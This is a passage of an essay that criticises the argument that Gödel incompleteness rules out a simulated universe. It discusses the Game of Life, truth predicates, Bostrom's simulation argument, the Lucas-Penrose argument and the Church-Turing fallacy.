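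The word "complete" has two meanings in this argument. Faizal and colleagues require the final theory to predict all physical phenomena at every scale, including what happens at the centre of a black hole. In Gödel's theorem, a complete theory is one that proves or disproves every sentence in its language. A theory could correctly predict the result of every experiment and still neither prove nor disprove that ZFC is consistent.

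General relativity has another kind of incompleteness, which the 2025 paper uses as a reason to seek a deeper theory. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that, under certain conditions, some paths of light in a model of space-time end after a finite length. Romero (2026), in *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*, compares this theorem with Gödel's and interprets it as a limit on particular models of space-time. A better theory of gravity may remove that limit. By contrast, new axioms can settle any given Gödel sentence, but other sentences remain undecided as long as a program can list all the axioms.

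### Proving and running

A more basic objection is that a simulation does not have to prove anything. *Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) illustrates this with the Game of Life, which John Conway devised around 1970. Each cell of an endless square grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A row of three live cells, for example, becomes a column of three and then a row again.

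Larger patterns can carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. One could build a pattern that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and brings a marked cell to life if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the marked cell stays dead forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it will. A laptop can still run the pattern until its memory runs out, because applying the rule to each cell doesn't depend on whether ZFC is consistent.

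The first four steps of the argument apply as well to the Game of Life as to quantum gravity. A theory of the game can have listable axioms and include arithmetic. It will then leave some truths about the game unproved, and one can define a truth predicate that covers them. But computers can simulate the Game of Life, so these steps are not enough to rule out a simulation.

A simulation that reproduces a world's behaviour also reproduces all the truths about that world, so requiring it to reproduce the truths as well adds no further condition. If the marked cell never comes to life, then it is true in the simulated game that it never does, whether or not anyone can prove it.

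In *Universe can't be a simulation?*, Denkenberger (2025) asked an online forum about the argument. One participant gave the same counterexample, and another passed on the objection that a computer outside our universe need not be limited to the axioms that describe our universe. A third said the usual opinion is that the universe is computable and called this opinion the Church-Turing thesis, which confuses the thesis with the world claim.

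Redden argues that the conclusion would follow only if the change from one physical state to the next required settling an undecidable question, which would be hypercomputation. This is right, but Redden also writes that nobody has shown such a process to be physically possible "due to the Church-Turing thesis", although the case against hypercomputers comes from physics rather than the thesis.

Faizal and colleagues do cite undecidability results from physics, including those on the spectral gap and on whether a many-particle system will thermalise, or settle into equilibrium. They suggest that smooth space-time emerges through thermalisation, and infer that this process must include steps that no algorithm can carry out. But a system can settle into equilibrium without anyone first determining that it will, and a program can still simulate it step by step, as with the fluid computers.

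### The truth predicate

The authors place four conditions on the predicate T:

1. Every sentence to which T applies holds in every model of F.
2. If F proves a sentence, the axioms for T include the statement that if the sentence holds, T applies to it.
3. T respects logical consequence, so if it applies to A and to "if A then B", it applies to B.
4. No program can list the sentences to which T applies.

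They claim that T certifies every Gödel sentence of F, but the first condition makes this impossible. Because F is a first-order theory, it proves every sentence that holds in all its models, by Gödel's completeness theorem. T can therefore apply only to sentences that F already proves. If the second condition is meant to make T apply to all of these, a program can list the sentences to which T applies, which contradicts the fourth condition.

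One could repair the definition by requiring only that the sentences be true of the ordinary whole numbers. For arithmetical sentences, T is then arithmetical truth, which is a respectable mathematical notion, and no program can list all the arithmetical truths. But its existence in mathematics is no reason to think it affects anything in nature. The authors reason by analogy with Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved space, which turned out to describe gravity. Physicists accepted that geometry because of observations such as the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and there is no comparable evidence for T. The authors do not identify any measurable quantity that is provably uncomputable, as *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* points out, so they assume what they need to prove.

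The *Journal of Holography Applications in Physics*, which published the argument, also published two favourable letters about it. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls the paper brave and original, and asks its authors to clarify that "non-algorithmic understanding" belongs to nature and not only to human minds. Khan has written related papers with Faizal, so he is not an independent referee. The other letter, *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, accepts that the universe is not a simulation but would give up the demand for a complete theory.

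The 2026 *Reply* to Khan's letter gives the proponents' best answer. Their claim is about nature, regardless of what human minds can do. The *Reply* argues that either a sound theory of everything includes non-algorithmic truths that are real features of the physical world, or reality itself is inconsistent. It accepts the first option because the second would erase the difference between true and false claims about the world.

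The reply is right that the truths about nature cannot contradict one another. By Gödel's theorem, if the language of physics includes arithmetic, it is also true that no program can list all the truths in that language and nothing else. This is an obstacle for anyone who hopes to derive every scientific truth from one final set of axioms, a hope the earlier essay attributes to the physicist Steven Weinberg. But the reply overlooks a third option. Nature could be consistent and develop by a computable rule even though no program can list all the truths about it, as is the case with the Game of Life. The reply therefore does not establish that any physical process is uncomputable.

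### What the simulation hypothesis requires

Even if nature did contain something uncomputable, we might still be living in a simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this in 2003. *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, describes the popular version, in which future generations have enough computing power to run many simulated universes whose inhabitants are conscious and don't know they are simulated. If simulated minds greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, and we cannot tell which kind we are, then we are probably simulated. Bostrom concluded more cautiously that either almost no civilisation reaches the point where it could run such simulations, or almost none that do choose to run many, or we almost certainly live in one.

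Faizal and colleagues take such proposals to assume that an algorithm can produce every physical truth. But Bostrom's argument requires only that the simulation be good enough that its inhabitants don't notice. A program could replace an uncomputable quantity with an approximation more accurate than any measurement they will ever make. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests looking for signs of approximation, such as rounding errors in how physical laws operate.

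A more relevant objection is that a simulation would require too much energy. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from the physical link between information and energy that it is nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. How well such an argument holds depends on whether the simulators' universe has laws like ours.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

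In their reply the authors say that they are not relying on a view about minds, but the original paper did. They argued there that science can survive the limits of algorithms because people can recognise truths that no algorithm can prove. If people cannot do this, T is of no use to any scientist. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Lucas, who published it in 1961, and to Penrose, who developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument is a short one:

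1. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the mathematical statements that a certain person can establish.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard rebuttal concerns the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent. Since F is assumed to be all of the person's mathematics, this means knowing that they will never contradict themselves, which people do not seem to know. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, spent years deriving arithmetic from a few basic laws, until Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1902 that the laws contradict each other. Putnam raised this objection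 in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

If a program lists every arithmetical sentence a particular mathematician will ever accept, one can construct a sentence that is true exactly when the program never lists it. The mathematician must either accept this sentence, in which case it is false, or never accept it, in which case it is true. In the second case, other people with good reason to trust the mathematician may be able to conclude that the sentence is true, but another program may also be able to derive it from the assumption that the mathematician is trustworthy.

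Penrose tried to avoid the problem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) by assuming that we know our own methods of proof are sound. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a machine.

In their reply, Faizal and colleagues misdescribe the standard objection when they write that critics and defenders agree that human mathematical thought is either inconsistent or partly non-algorithmic. According to that objection, our mathematical thought may be both consistent and algorithmic, but we cannot prove its consistency and may be unable to find out which algorithm it follows.

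### The Church-Turing fallacy

The failure of the Lucas-Penrose argument does not show that the mind is a computer. Some writers have instead tried to infer this from the Church-Turing thesis, an error that Copeland named the Church-Turing fallacy. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in a 1951 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of idealised neurons that, with an added tape, can compute whatever Turing machines can. Von Neumann took this to show that a suitable finite network can produce any behaviour that one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. In 1990, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that a computer with the right program and enough time and memory can compute "any rule-governed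 input–output function".

Both statements are too strong. A single sentence can define the correct answer to every halting question, but no computer can give all those answers.

The Church-Turing thesis implies that if the brain computes in the ordinary sense of following an effective method, a Turing machine can compute the same functions. But the thesis gives no reason to believe that the brain computes in this sense. Piccinini points out that the brain might instead compute functions that no Turing machine can, or work by processes that are not computations at all.

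The physical versions of the thesis do not close this gap. The modest version covers only systems that compute, and it leaves open whether the brain, the weather or the solar system is such a system. If the brain does compute, the modest version implies that it is not a hypercomputer. This is plausible, since neurons are unlikely to have access to anything like a Malament-Hogarth spacetime.

The bold version covers every physical system, including the brain, but Piccinini argues that truly random processes already refute it. Even if some version of it were true, it would do little to help computationalism about the mind. Computationalism is supposed to explain what is special about mental capacities such as arithmetic, and a property that brains share with every other physical system can't explain that.

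People still use the argument from physics. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, October 2026) disputes a version that starts from Deutsch's principle and concludes that a computer could simulate a brain and so match human intelligence. It objects that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could measure the starting state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles involved. This is a fair reply to that argument, but it does not show that machines cannot match people, because a machine need not copy a brain particle by particle.

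Even if computationalism is true and a Turing machine could do everything a human mind does, a person could still hold a theory whose predictions are uncomputable. For example, people can understand the imaginary law that puts a particle at K metres, but its prediction would be uncomputable.

The derivation claim covers only what people can derive by rule. It leaves out the skill that Kuhn thought students acquire from worked examples, which is choosing the right equations for a new kind of problem. Computationalism would extend the claim to this skill, because if the mind is Turing-computable, some program could choose the equations as well as a trained physicist does. Evidence for this would have to come from studying how people and machines solve such problems.
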